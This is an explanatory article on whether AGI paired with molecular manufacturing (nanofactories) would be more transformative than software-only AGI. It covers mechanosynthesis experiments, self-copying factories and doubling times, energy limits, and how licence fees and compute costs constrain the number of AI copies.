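# AGI with Molecular Manufacturing Compared with Software-Only AGI

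## Molecular manufacturing, software-only AGI and the question of which matters more

Molecular manufacturing, often called atomically precise manufacturing, is a proposed way to make things by using machinery to guide molecules into chosen positions, where they bond into large products with a precise atomic structure. It does not yet exist. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do any cognitive task about as well as skilled people can. Some futurists have argued that AGI would change the world far more if it arrived together with molecular manufacturing than it would as software alone. Others think that software would be enough by itself, or that ordinary robots would do the physical work and nanotechnology would add little.

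Writers disagree partly about facts, such as how fast factories could copy themselves, and partly because they mean different things by the same words, especially "nanotechnology" and "licence".

### Molecular manufacturing and the nanofactory

Ordinary industry handles huge numbers of atoms at once. A foundry pours metal, and a chemist stirs a flask and lets molecules collide until enough of them react. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that has promoted nanotechnology since the 1980s, calls this "bulk technology" in its glossary, *Some terms used in discussing nanotechnology and other anticipated technologies*. Mechanosynthesis instead controls a reaction by controlling where the molecules are. A positioned tool brings reactive molecules together at a chosen site, and the mechanical force it applies drives the reaction, as heat or light does in conventional chemistry.

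Researchers at CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, have done this on a very small scale. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used a scanning tunnelling microscope, which maps a surface by measuring the tiny electric current between the surface and a probe just above it. In their version, the probes are tall molecules standing on a silicon wafer, and the workpiece is a flat silicon chip that hangs over them. The operators first strip two hydrogen atoms from the chip's coating, leaving a pair of reactive spots. They then knock a protective iodine atom off one of the molecules to expose two reactive carbon atoms at its tip. They line the molecule up with the spots, set the voltage to zero and bring the surfaces together, going 50 picometres (trillionths of a metre) further on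 each try, until the carbon bonds to the chip. As they draw the surfaces apart, the carbon pair breaks off its carrier molecule and stays on the chip.

This worked in 184 of 197 attempts (93%), and the group then drew an X from nine carbon pairs, or 18 atoms, at 4 kelvin (about −269 °C). The company's chemists can also remove atoms. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, found that on bare silicon the original carrier molecule left its carbon behind only about half the time. They replaced one germanium atom in it with carbon and shortened its legs, and the new tool pulled a silicon atom off the surface in all 163 attempts.

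In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, K. Eric Drexler, the engineer whose books made molecular manufacturing widely known, explains that he means mechanically guided chemistry, in which machinery constrains the motion of bound molecules and makes their bonding reliable. He warns against picturing tiny fingers that pick up loose atoms. The Ottawa experiments fit his description of mechanically guided chemistry because, in the group's account of the mechanism, the carbon pair forms its new bond before breaking the old one.

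A nanofactory would carry out such reactions on an industrial scale. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a loose group of researchers around Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, describes a system perhaps small enough to sit on a desktop. It would take in simple hydrocarbons such as natural gas or acetylene, along with electricity and cooling, and produce large objects made of diamondoid, meaning diamond and other solids of similar stiffness and strength. To build one, engineers would have to make small parts by mechanosynthesis, assemble them into components under computer control, and run millions of assembly lines in parallel. They would also need software to design the parts and test them in simulation.

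In *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler proposed machinery that could assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (less than three hours), according to a 2015 review by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. That is still a long way off, since the X has 18 atoms and a kilogram of diamond contains about 5 × 10²⁵. The review found no scientific consensus on whether the full proposal is feasible even in principle.

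Drexler's list also includes production systems that double their own capital stock in under 10,000 seconds. A nanofactory would be made of the same kind of parts it produces, so it could build another nanofactory. This ability probably matters more to the argument about AGI than atomic precision does, because machinery that copies itself could change how fast the whole economy grows, while better materials would improve products one at a time.

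Most of what is now called nanotechnology has neither property in full. The US government's research programme defines nanotechnology broadly enough to include carbon nanotubes, folded DNA and scanning microscopes. Open Philanthropy excludes these from atomically precise manufacturing because none of them lets a user program the manufacture of large objects, as a nanofactory would.

Chip-making comes closer to molecular manufacturing, since a modern chip has working parts only nanometres across. But a chip plant can't make another chip plant, and chip-makers leave the positions of most individual atoms to chance. They use lithography, projecting a pattern onto a wafer and then etching material away or depositing it in bulk.

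### Software-only AGI

Software-only AGI is AGI that runs on existing kinds of computers and acts on the physical world only through existing people, machines and firms. It lacks a new physical means of production. Even if it were a superb chemist, it would still have to order its reagents from a supplier.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, counts a system as AGI if an employer could give it the jobs that now go to capable staff or freelancers and get them done properly for a similar price. Binder points out that AI systems already produce original proofs on long-standing open problems in mathematics, and that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code.

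Software can get physical work done by hiring people. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Andon Labs, a company that sets AI agents to run small businesses, put an agent named Luna in charge of a shop in San Francisco, and Luna hired two full-time workers. They are formally employees of Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. When the company's café needed a barista, its lead agent posted the job, screened the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made the offers. Co-founder Lukas Petersson said the agents do best in the simplest businesses, and joked that his company has yet to find an API for a coffee maker, meaning an interface through which a program could operate one. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* describes a site where AI agents pay people to make deliveries, take photographs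 or attend events.

Existing machines are open to software as well. Language models now run robot arms and fly drones, Binder notes.

So software-only AGI could do a lot in the physical world, but it would have difficulty multiplying the workers and physical resources it uses there. Andon Labs could start a thousand copies of Luna for the price of the computing. However, a thousand shops staffed like the first would need two thousand workers, a thousand leases and a great deal of stock.

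An AGI that controls robots already on the market is still software-only in the sense used here. But if AI-run factories begin to build robots that build more factories, that is a new means of production, even without nanotechnology. Binder's article is about this case, which writers often call an industrial explosion. In a software intelligence explosion, by contrast, AI progress accelerates because AI keeps improving AI software, while the stock of chips stays the same.

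### Transformative change and doubling time

"Transformative" here means a change in how people live and produce on the scale of the Industrial Revolution or larger. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* defines transformative AI in nearly the same way but adds that the change would happen in a vastly shorter time. The Lab tracks 12 economic indicators, and as of July 2026 it saw no decisive evidence of such a transformation. Growth in output and productivity looked ordinary. Capital's share of income and the share of software and research in private fixed assets did show what the Lab classes as strong evidence, but both had been rising since well before the current AI boom.

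The historical benchmark is an earlier acceleration in economic growth. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum, the economist Robin Hanson used estimates by the economic historian Bradford DeLong to show that world output doubled about every 900 years for most of the past seven millennia. Within the last few centuries, the doubling time fell towards 15 years.

Doubling time, the time a growing quantity takes to double, is the handiest measure for comparing the rival forecasts, because small differences in it have very large effects. Suppose someone starts with one tonne of machinery that can make more machinery, and wants a billion tonnes. Ten doublings multiply the stock by 1,024, or roughly a thousand. Twenty multiply it by about a million and thirty by about a billion:

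2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824

The job therefore takes 30 doublings whatever the technology. That means 30 days at one doubling a day, 30 years at one a year, and 180 years at one every six years. The table lists these cases alongside the rates that writers have estimated or proposed.

| Case | Doubling time | Time for 30 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| World output before industry (IEEE Spectrum) | 900 years | 27,000 years |
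| World output since the Industrial Revolution (IEEE Spectrum) | 15 years | 450 years |
| Illustration | 6 years | 180 years |
| Fully automated industry using 2017 US methods (Binder) | about 1 year | about 30 years |
| Illustration | 1 day | 30 days |
| Drexler's proposed production systems (Open Philanthropy) | under 10,000 seconds | under 3.5 days |

The rows measure different things. Hanson's figures cover everything the world produces, Binder's cover physical output in an economy that needs no human labour, and Drexler's cover the machinery alone. The last column also assumes that nothing interrupts the doubling. In practice growth can meet a bottleneck, an input so scarce or slow that adding more of the other inputs achieves little. Each doubling adds as much as had accumulated before it, so even a late interruption greatly reduces the total. Growth that stops after 25 doublings leaves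 about 34 million tonnes, only 3% of the total after 30.

### Two kinds of licence

People who say that licences would hold AGI back may mean commercial licences, which are an owner's paid permission to use or copy software or a design, or government licences, which are a state's permission to build, release, export or use a technology. Binder mentions a recent government restriction, the temporary export controls that the United States put on Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable 5 days after its release.

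The difference between a fee and a state's refusal matters because they have different remedies. The owner of an AI system can lower or waive the fee, or use the system in its own business and charge nobody, but changing the fee does not help when a state refuses permission. Both obstacles could also apply to nanofactories. A nanofactory would run on design files that somebody might own, and governments would have a strong reason to control it, since Open Philanthropy expects the technology to make weapons easier to develop and mass-produce.

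### The 2010 conference and the positions since

In January 2010 the Foresight Institute held a two-day conference on "the Synergy of Molecular Manufacturing and AGI". The blog Boing Boing (2010) relayed the announcement. The meeting marked 20 years since the institute's first nanotechnology conference. According to *Foresight 2010*, the original vision of nanotechnology combined atomic precision with "autogenous", or self-reproducing, systems, but researchers had pursued atomic precision and largely neglected self-reproduction. The organisers saw self-reproduction as the link between molecular manufacturing and AGI, and promised a programme ranging from nanofactories to self-improving AIs.

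They also said that economies had grown by up to 7% a year since the Industrial Revolution, while computing capability had grown by up to 70% a year under Moore's Law, the long exponential improvement of computer chips. At those rates, economies double in a little over ten years and computing capability in about 16 months. The organisers asked what would happen if manufacturing and intellectual work moved to the faster rate. The comparison is loose evidence because it sets whole economies beside one unusually fast-improving product, but it clearly shows the hope behind the conference.

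The Foresight Institute later posted 17 videos of the event, including talks on "Economics of Nanotech and AI" and the design of friendly AI. In his slides, *Roadmaps to Nanotech and AGI*, nanotechnology researcher J. Storrs Hall compared both technologies with the Industrial Revolution and gave each a separate take-off point.

Drexler now writes that "AI is pivotal; physical technologies are secondary", because AI-driven progress in robotics, production and research would have broadly similar effects anyway. The economists Trammell and Korinek give more weight to the physical side. In their analysis, automating production so fully that machines can replicate themselves would raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not. Recent forecasts still include molecular manufacturing, but at a late stage. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*,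 put it third, after a phase in which AI directs human workers and another in which robots build robots. *The industrial explosion* suggests that AI-directed human labour could raise physical output tenfold within a few years, before robot factories begin to double about once a year.

Four positions run through this literature:

- Molecular manufacturing would make AGI far more transformative, because self-copying factories could bring to physical goods the pace of change that computing already has, or, as Hall wrote in *Foresight — with Peripheral Vision*, make virtually everything change "at Moore's Law rates".
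- AGI that is only software would fall well short of that, because licence fees, the need for paying customers, and scarce computers, energy and materials would hold it back.
- Software alone is enough, because AI that accelerates research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues.
- Ordinary robots and factories, under AGI control and building more of their own kind, would do most of the work, so that the transformation would not have to wait for nanotechnology.

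## The case that molecular manufacturing would make AGI far more transformative

J. Storrs Hall makes the fullest case for this position. He starts by arguing that a technology changes the world when its products help people make more of the technology, a property he calls autogeny. Steam engines had this property because they powered machine tools, which made more and better steam engines. Hall's counterexample is the satellite-navigation unit, which plans routes across a continent and speaks the directions. It would have amazed an AI researcher of the 1960s, but owning one doesn't help anyone build the next AI device.

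The Foresight Institute also counted science and any mind that learns as autogenous, and hoped that a better understanding of autogeny in software would lead to true AI.

Hall's candidates for autogeny also include living cells, ordinary software, desktop fabricators, and factories in which humanoid robots build humanoid robots, so to make the case for molecular manufacturing in particular, he has to show that atomic precision improves the copying. In a primer for policymakers, *Nanotechnology* (2024), Hall gives two reasons. Matter is digital at the scale of atoms, since two atoms are either bonded or not, so a machine could copy a part exactly, as cells copy DNA. Small parts also move faster than large ones. The bacterium *E. coli* has both advantages and doubles in 20 minutes, while the world economy, by Hall's figures, has doubled about every 25 years since the Industrial Revolution.

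He also requires that the system be able to make every part it contains. Ordinary factories don't meet this requirement because they buy their chips, motors and bearings from other factories.

### Technical and economic take-off

Hall distinguishes technical take-off, when a technology first works in its essential form, from economic take-off, when it starts to change the economy. The table summarizes the examples in his slides.

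| Technology | Technical take-off | Economic take-off |
|---|---|---|
| Steam power | Watt's engine, machine tools, high-pressure steam | Railways, steamships, factories |
| Aircraft | The Wright brothers' controllable aeroplane | Airmail, wartime fighters, passenger services |
| Computers | Machines that store programs as data | Accounting, databases, engineering, process control |
| Nanotechnology | Molecular machine tools | Nanofactories, cheap and very strong materials |
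| AGI | Self-improving software | Trainable AI, useful robots, self-driving cars, natural-language interfaces |

Hall compares technical take-off, which proves the concept and attracts money, to a crack in a dam. He thinks the technology's abilities at that point matter much more than the route to it, because engineers will do everything differently afterwards. For many technologies, he thinks the key ability is making more of itself.

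AI has not followed the order in the last row. Companies were selling chatbots and rides in driverless cars before software did much to improve itself. So the scheme is a poor guide to when each stage will arrive, but it explains why Hall cares more about a crude molecular machine tool that could build a better one than about any number of useful nanomaterials.

### Information first, then machinery

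Hall also argues from history that computers have prepared the way for a physical revolution. In a passage quoted in Foresight Institute's *What Foresight is about*, he calls each great acceleration a "ka-boom", where the "ka" is an advance in handling information and the "boom" is the physical application of the new knowledge. In his account, writing and earlier marks such as tallies came before agriculture, and printing and science came before the Industrial Revolution. Computers and the internet are the latest ka, and their boom has yet to come.

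Hall uses this to estimate how fast the next economy will grow. The number of scientific papers doubled about every 15 years from the 1700s, and the industrial economy later settled at the same pace. Computing has doubled roughly once a year, so he expects the next economy to do the same. He gets a similar answer from the sizes of the earlier jumps in growth. He estimates that agriculture sped up growth 250 times and industry 60 times, about a quarter as much. If the next speedup is a quarter of industry's, growth would be 15 times faster, and the doubling time would fall from 15 years to one.

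Two earlier jumps are weak evidence for a third, and Hall calls the exercise a shot in the dark because nobody can measure how fast proto-writing spread. Full writing also appeared thousands of years after farming. Still, he concluded that economic growth would rise from about 5% a year to between 70% and 100% over roughly a decade, probably in the 2020s, 2030s or 2040s.

This forecast requires surprisingly little of nanotechnology. As the Foresight Institute points out, a nanofactory would only have to copy itself every year and a half for the physical economy to grow at the pace of Moore's Law. Drexler's proposed nanofactory would do so in less than 10,000 seconds, about 4,700 times faster. Even if he overestimated the speed by a factor of a thousand, the machinery could still reach Hall's growth rates. This margin is probably the strongest part of the argument.

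### Seven per cent and seventy per cent

The 2010 conference's contrast between economies growing at 7% a year and computing growing at 70% expresses the same hope. For a quantity that grows by a fraction g each year,

doubling time = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g)

An economy growing at 7% a year doubles in 0.693 ÷ 0.0677, or 10.2 years, while one growing at 70% a year doubles in 0.693 ÷ 0.531, or 1.3 years (16 months). Over 30 years, the slower rate multiplies an economy by about 7.6 and the faster one by about 8 million.

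Physical goods could not reach the faster rate the way computing did. Chip-makers improved their products mainly by shrinking the transistors, which made them faster, cooler and cheaper. A house that shrank by half every 16 months would soon be too small to live in. An economy of houses, vehicles and machines would have to grow by making more of them, which takes more energy and material each time. Hall's case therefore depends on self-copying factories to bring the production of physical goods up to the faster rate.

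### Cheaper and denser computers

Nanofactories could make it cheaper to build the computers an AGI runs on. Copying software costs almost nothing, but each working copy of an AGI needs a computer, and advanced chips are expensive to make. *Nanotechnology's spring* (Works in Progress, 2022) estimates state-of-the-art transistors at ten billion dollars per kilogram, compared with less than two dollars per kilogram for silicon. If nanofactories made both the chips and more nanofactories, competition could push the price of a chip down towards the cost of its materials and energy, although somebody would still have to pay for the design.

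The computers would also use far less power. According to GiveWell's 2015 review, *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, Drexler proposed machines that carry out 10¹⁶ instructions per second per watt, and a way to cool a cubic centimetre of machinery that gives off 100,000 watts. Together these figures imply that a computer of that size could carry out 10²¹ instructions per second. Today's AI chips perform roughly 10¹² to 10¹³ simple operations per joule, so they would need between 100 megawatts and a gigawatt, the output of a power station, to perform 10²¹ operations per second. An instruction and an operation are not quite the same unit, but the difference in power is a thousandfold or more, too large for that to matter much.

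Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, accept this step in the argument and consider it a danger. If an AI were improving itself, faster computers would leave people less time to train it to behave well. They quote the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel, who thinks a very fast take-off is unlikely but wants AGI to arrive before technologies such as nanotechnology, so that the hardware for such a take-off is not already in place.

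### Instruments and machines

A software-only AGI has to send its designs to outside manufacturers and wait. An AGI with a nanofactory could make a prototype, test it and make a better one the same day. GiveWell mentions this shorter cycle as a reason to expect faster development of weapons, and the same reasoning applies to medicines and laboratory equipment. Laboratory equipment might also become more capable. Hall expects the first artificial nerves to serve as research tools that let scientists study a living brain in detail.

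Molecular manufacturing would improve robots most by giving them better motors. In Hall's view, their senses are already nearly good enough, since an ordinary phone can detect light, sound, its own orientation and the touch of a finger. But no motor yet combines the speed, power, versatility, lightness and give of the human hand. Human muscle delivers about 30 watts per kilogram at its peak. Drexler's calculations put molecular electric motors at 100 billion watts per kilogram, so 10 micrograms of them could deliver as much power as all the muscles in a man's body. Combining these motors with structural materials 250 times as strong as bone, Hall estimates that a robot of human size and strength would weigh less than a pound without its batteries.

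Heat would limit how much of this machinery could run in one place. Robert Freitas, of the Nanofactory Collaboration, explains in *Economic Impact of the Personal Nanofactory* (2006) that the heat a product generates grows with its volume, while the surface that releases the heat grows more slowly. A kilogram of Drexler's motors running at full power would give out as much energy as a hundred large power stations. Designers would have to either use the motors very sparingly, spread through mostly inactive structures, or run them far below peak power.

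### Factories that copy themselves

An AGI can copy its software in minutes. With self-copying factories, it could also multiply the equipment it controls. Hall calculates that if a single nanofactory could make another in a day, there would be four for every person on Earth after five weeks, given enough raw materials and energy.

Other writers assume different rates. Hall's nanofactory makes its own weight in an hour. Freitas assumes a 10-kilogram machine that makes one kilogram an hour, or its own weight in ten hours. In a scenario published by the Lifeboat Foundation, a tabletop machine builds a duplicate in 15 hours, and there are 200 million machines after about 18 days. All of these designs are theoretical, but even the slowest would produce its own weight hundreds of times faster than Hall's growth forecast requires, which is once every year and a half.

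Even with equipment that quickly copies itself, a shortage of workers would limit growth. IEET's *Next Big Thing*, an article about molecular manufacturing, quotes Robin Hanson as saying that once machines can do almost every task people do, their number can grow as fast as the economy needs, so population no longer holds growth back. Under simple growth models, the economy could then double in a month, a week or less.

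A textbook production function shows why the workers matter so much. Let output Y depend on capital K and labour L:

Y = K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

If capital doubles and labour stays the same, output rises by only 26%. Even a billionfold increase in capital raises output just a thousandfold. But if labour also doubles, output doubles, and it can keep doubling. AGI could provide the extra labour, because the factories would make computers for new copies to run on and robots for them to control.

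This is the strongest reason to expect the two technologies to achieve more together than separately. Without AGI, there would soon be too few people to design nanofactories' products and put them to use, while AGI without nanofactories would run short of equipment. In the model's equation, any machinery that could copy itself without human help would have the same effect, even if it weren't atomically precise. The case for nanotechnology therefore depends on how much faster or cheaper its copying would be.

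### The loop between design and hardware

AGI would also benefit nanotechnology, because a nanofactory would be extremely hard to design. By Hall's count, a car has about 30,000 parts and a bacterium about 10 million, and he expects nanofactories to have billions. An engineer who spent one minute on each of a billion parts would need 1,900 years. Most of the parts would be repeats, as in a computer chip, so the real task would be smaller, but still far beyond what people could do by hand.

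Drexler predicted in the 1980s that automated design would let people build nanosystems too complex for human designers. In Foresight Institute's *Nanotech and AI*, Hall says this came true so early that engineers take it for granted. In the 1990s, Hall wrote a program that designed microprocessors from a list of the instructions they had to execute. By then, fewer people were calling such programs AI.

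Foresight Institute's *From Feynman to Nanofactories* describes how engineering software and nanofactories could improve each other. The software could design products for nanofactories thousands of times faster than human teams. Nanofactories could make computers thousands of times more powerful and thousands of times cheaper. Running on those computers, the software would produce better designs, including designs for the next nanofactory and the next computer.

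Two things weaken this loop. First, the Foresight Institute says that the design software would not need the full range of human thought, so specialised programs might do much of the design work without AGI. Second, the loop can't start until somebody builds a nanofactory. AGI could help to design the first one, but it would have to run on ordinary chips and rely on experiments in ordinary laboratories.

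### Rebuilding the United States in a week

Hall's book *Where Is My Flying Car?* estimates that mature nanotechnology could replace the entire capital stock of the United States, meaning every building, factory, road, bridge, vehicle and ship, in a week. Hall first published the book himself, no later than October 2018, when Bayesian Investor reviewed it under the same title, and Stripe Press published a new edition in 2021. Works in Progress reports Hall's account that he and Freitas reached the estimate independently. The Roots of Progress' *Progress, stagnation, and flying cars* repeats the estimate but credits only Hall.

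Works in Progress values the capital stock at about $80 trillion and calculates that replacing it every week would mean a GDP of four quadrillion dollars a year, about 160 times the present figure. That is a misleading measure of income because it prices the goods as if they were still scarce. Freitas estimates that nanofactory products would cost at least $0.30 a kilogram, excluding materials and energy. At that price, ten billion tonnes of goods would cost $3 trillion.

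A better test uses physical quantities, starting from an assumed round figure of 100 billion tonnes for the American capital stock. That is about 300 tonnes per resident, most of it concrete, sand and gravel. Freitas thinks much stronger materials could reasonably make durable goods ten times lighter, so ten billion tonnes might do the same job.

The energy needed per kilogram is much less certain. Hall's nanofactory uses about a kilowatt to make a kilogram in an hour, which is 3.6 megajoules per kilogram. Freitas (2000) assumed about 100 megajoules per kilogram in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*. The table shows what both figures imply. The last column assumes that the rebuilding could use all the energy the United States now consumes, at a rate of about 3 terawatts (trillion watts).

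| Weight to build | Energy per kilogram | Power needed to finish in a week | Time at 3 terawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion tonnes | 3.6 MJ | 600 terawatts | nearly 4 years |
| 100 billion tonnes | 100 MJ | 16,500 terawatts | about 106 years |
| 10 billion tonnes | 3.6 MJ | 60 terawatts | under 5 months |
| 10 billion tonnes | 100 MJ | 1,650 terawatts | nearly 11 years |

The world uses about 20 terawatts of power. Even the most favourable case in the table would require three times that much, delivered to one country for a week.

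The higher energy estimate looks closer to the truth. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) calculates a theoretical minimum for its proposed assembler by assuming that the assembler releases one bond's worth of energy for every bond it makes. For pure diamond, that minimum is about 56 megajoules per kilogram. The proposed device would use tens of thousands of times as much. Hall's kilowatt figure may include only external power and omit the chemical energy in a feedstock such as acetylene, which is a fuel.

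Enthusiasts were arguing about the energy needed per kilogram long before Hall's book. In 1999 one of them calculated that solar collectors producing 400 kilowatts could build only about 10 kilograms of sapphire an hour, so a mansion like Bill Gates's would take five years to build. Finney (1999) replied by email, surprised that it would take so long and wondering whether the energy cost was wrong by a couple of orders of magnitude. The calculation implies about 156 megajoules per kilogram, and a hundredth of that would be lower than even Hall's figure.

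Materials would be as hard to supply as energy. The builders would have to gather ten billion tonnes of carbon in seven days, roughly as much as the world releases in a year by burning fossil fuels. They could take it from the air, but Hall warns that widespread use of machines that do this might remove enough carbon dioxide to starve plants.

The nanofactories would have to be built first. Producing ten billion tonnes in a week would take about 60 million tonnes of nanofactories at Hall's rate of production, or 180 kilograms for each American, and ten times as much at Freitas's slower rate. If engineers started with one kilogram of nanofactories and doubled it every day, they would need more than five weeks to reach 60 million tonnes. Freitas also estimates that the planet can tolerate the waste heat from only about 10 kilograms of active nanomachinery per person. That limit applies to steady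 heating, so a country might exceed it for a week, but not permanently.

The one-week estimate describes how fast the machinery might work if energy, materials and factories were already in place, so it is not a realistic building schedule. But a country that needed five months, or even eleven years, to replace everything it had built would still have gone through a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution. The argument for combining nanotechnology with AGI therefore holds even if rebuilding takes much longer than a week.

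### Hall's limits and his dates

Hall does not expect the economy to grow as fast as his machines could copy themselves. He explains in the primer that speeding up one motor doesn't speed up a whole industrial system, because some other part often can't use the extra output. Such bottlenecks are especially common where new technology meets old factories. He tells readers not to expect doubling times of microseconds, or even the 20 minutes a bacterium takes. He thinks the pace of Moore's Law, which doubled computing power about every year and a half, probably allows for most of the bottlenecks, because it was achieved in an economy with real delays.

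The same primer describes robots and nanofactories that double every four hours and number a billion within a week. This is compatible with a doubling time of a year and a half only if the four-hour figure applies to a well-supplied new settlement with every blueprint ready in advance, and the longer figure applies to an economy. Hall's earlier forecast of 70% to 100% growth fits the slower rate. His projection of ten billion times as much machinery if nanotechnology arrives in 2050 also fits. That increase takes 33 doublings, or 50 years at a year and a half each, which runs to 2100.

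Energy limits would interrupt this growth well before then. The Earth receives about 10,000 times as much energy from sunlight as people use, according to The Roots of Progress. If energy use grew in step with the machinery, it would match all of that sunlight after 20 years. The Foresight Institute accepts that there would be too little fuel and nowhere to put the heat, and concludes that the machines would have to be extremely efficient and mostly in space. Hall, in his summary of *Where Is My Flying Car?*, says that nanotechnology and nuclear power need each other "desperately". He compares nanotechnology without abundant energy to precision machining without steam, which would have given the world only bicycles. AGI and nanofactories together would therefore still fall short of what he promises unless the energy supply grew with them.

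His dates have been only partly accurate. In 2009 he guessed that real AI was about a decade away and real nanotechnology a decade beyond that, or about 2019 and 2029. He was right that AI would come first, but his date for it was several years early, since no system in 2019 could do the full range of work that capable staff do. AI now writes much of the code for its own successors, which is the kind of feedback he had in mind. He also expected the 2010s to be for desktop fabricators what the 1980s were for personal computers. Hobbyists did buy 3D printers in that decade, but the printers could not make their own motors and chips.

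In 2009 Hall put mature nanotechnology 20 years away. In 2024 he wrote that it would probably need at least two or three decades of focused research and billions of dollars. If his later estimate is right, nanofactories will arrive in the mid-2040s at the earliest, barely within the period in which he expected growth to jump. A jump in the 2020s or 2030s would have to come from AI and whatever machinery it can use before then.

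## The case that licences, customers and scarce resources would limit software-only AGI

If nanofactories are still two decades away, AGI will probably arrive first as software. Some people expect such software to change the world more slowly than its ease of copying suggests, because developers need paying customers, owners may restrict copying, and every working copy needs a computer and electricity. Nobody seems to have combined these points into one argument. The blogger Brian Wang argues that money and computing would be limits. The economist David Friedman analyses AI as property but doesn't conclude that software-only AGI would disappoint.

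*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) counts AGI as transformative only if it can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. A superhuman system that costs more than the people it would replace would not qualify. The paper's forecast now looks much too pessimistic, but its point about cost still holds.

### Brian Wang's argument

In about 2020 Wang, who writes the technology blog NextBigFuture, argued that AGI would rise slowly and visibly. A developer would need billions of dollars of computing and data, and would have to make the system profitable at each stage. His one exception was a company that also had molecular nanotechnology, which could gain vastly more computing power and rise much faster.

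Paying for each stage out of profits would be slow. Suppose each generation of a system costs ten times as much as the last and earns back twice its cost. A first generation that costs $1 billion brings in $2 billion, only a fifth of the $10 billion needed for the second. The company then has to keep selling the old system for much longer or find outside investors. Having to sell the system also makes it harder to hide.

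Wang was right about the expense. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), a leading model now costs billions of dollars to develop, and only five companies have been able to afford one. But investors have been willing to pay before the profits arrive. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $95 billion and OpenAI raised $122 billion in the first three quarters of the year. So a developer has to convince investors at each stage that the profits will come. That is easier than meeting Wang's condition, though investors can change their minds quickly.

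The growth of large AI sites has been visible from satellites. The International Energy Agency (IEA) is following 93 of them this way, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. A company could still hide what the models at those sites can do.

The claim that computing power grows slowly has held up worst. Wang (2025), in *Now is the Artificial Intelligence Singularity*, says computing for AI has grown fivefold a year, or about 15,000-fold in six years, while Moore's Law took 20 years to produce a 1,000-fold increase.

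His exception makes sense if nanotechnology works as Drexler proposed. One cubic centimetre of Drexler's machinery would run 10²¹ instructions per second, roughly matching 500,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, peaks at about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple operations per second. All the AI chips sold worldwide by mid-2026 were equivalent to about 31 million H100s. At that rate, about 60 cubic centimetres of machinery, the volume of a small coffee cup, could replace them all and would use 6 megawatts. This comparison ignores memory, which often limits AI chips more than speed does. Even if it overstates the machinery's performance by a factor of a thousand, the machinery needed would fit in a bathtub, and its owner would no longer need billions of dollars from customers to buy computers.

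### Friedman on AI as property

Friedman gave his analysis at the Foresight Institute's 2010 conference, and the blog plusultratech later published a transcript, *David Friedman* (2011). He describes two kinds of AI. One has human-level intelligence but no purposes or rights of its own, so it is a tool, like Microsoft Word. Microsoft, rather than the program, might object if someone made too many copies of Word. The other kind is a person, with consciousness and aims.

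Friedman uses the "iron law of wages" of the nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo to work out how many copies of an AI its owner would make. Under this law, the population grows until wages are just high enough to maintain it. For an AI, the equivalent of that wage is the cost of its power and hardware. If many owners have similar AIs, each gains by running one more copy, because most of the resulting drop in earnings affects other owners' copies. They keep adding copies until each one barely covers its costs.

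An owner whose AI can solve certain problems that no other AI can would limit the number of copies, because extra copies would mainly reduce what the owner could charge for the existing ones. This is the strongest support Friedman's lecture gives to the idea that licences would hold AGI back, but it applies only while the AI has no close substitute.

He doubts that such positions last long in software. VisiCalc dominated spreadsheets until Lotus replaced it, and a better product can take over quickly when each extra copy costs almost nothing.

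If AIs were people and owned themselves, their numbers would depend on the law and on what they wanted. An AI that owned its copies and cared nothing for them would act like any other owner. If every copy had full rights, there might be few or many. Friedman imagines an AI that enjoys being unique and refuses to copy itself, so paying its creator a higher fee wouldn't produce more copies.

Friedman did not consider what AGI and nanofactories might do together, a complaint that an attendee made about both his talk and Robin Hanson's in SKMurphy's *Foresight 2010 Conference Day Two*. Friedman did apply much the same economics to each technology separately, since a design for a nanotech product would also be expensive to create and cheap to copy. In an example from the first half of his lecture, which plusultratech also transcribed, a company spends $100 million designing a car and sells it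 for $20,000. Rivals then take one apart and sell exact copies for $500, so the company can keep its price high only if it can stop them.

### What a licence fee does to the number of copies

A small example shows how much a fee could restrict an AGI. Let p be the price of using one copy for some fixed period, and let Q be the number of copies that customers want at that price:

Q = 100 − 2p

Running a copy costs 1. A company that owns the only licence earns

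profit = (p − 1)(100 − 2p) = −2p² + 102p − 100

Profit peaks where its slope, −4p + 102, is zero, which gives a price of 25.5. At that price, customers buy 49 copies. If anyone could run the same AI without permission, sellers would undercut one another until the price fell to 1, and customers would buy 98.

| Case | Price | Copies in use | Seller's profit | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
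| One licensor, one price | 25.5 | 49 | 1,200.5 | 600.25 |
| Competition | 1 | 98 | 0 | 2,401 |
| One licensor who charges each customer the most they would pay | 1 to 50 | 98 | 2,401 | 0 |

Customers gain the difference between what they would have paid and what they do pay. Under the single-price licence, a quarter of the total possible gain is lost because 49 copies worth more than their running cost never run.

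A sole licensor facing any straight-line demand curve and a constant running cost sells half as much as competing sellers would. The loss can be larger with other demand curves. For example, if every 1% cut in price raised sales by about 2%, the licensor would charge twice the running cost and sell a quarter as many copies as competing sellers would. These losses are serious, but they amount to one or two doublings, while the growth that enthusiasts expect from AGI would take dozens of doublings.

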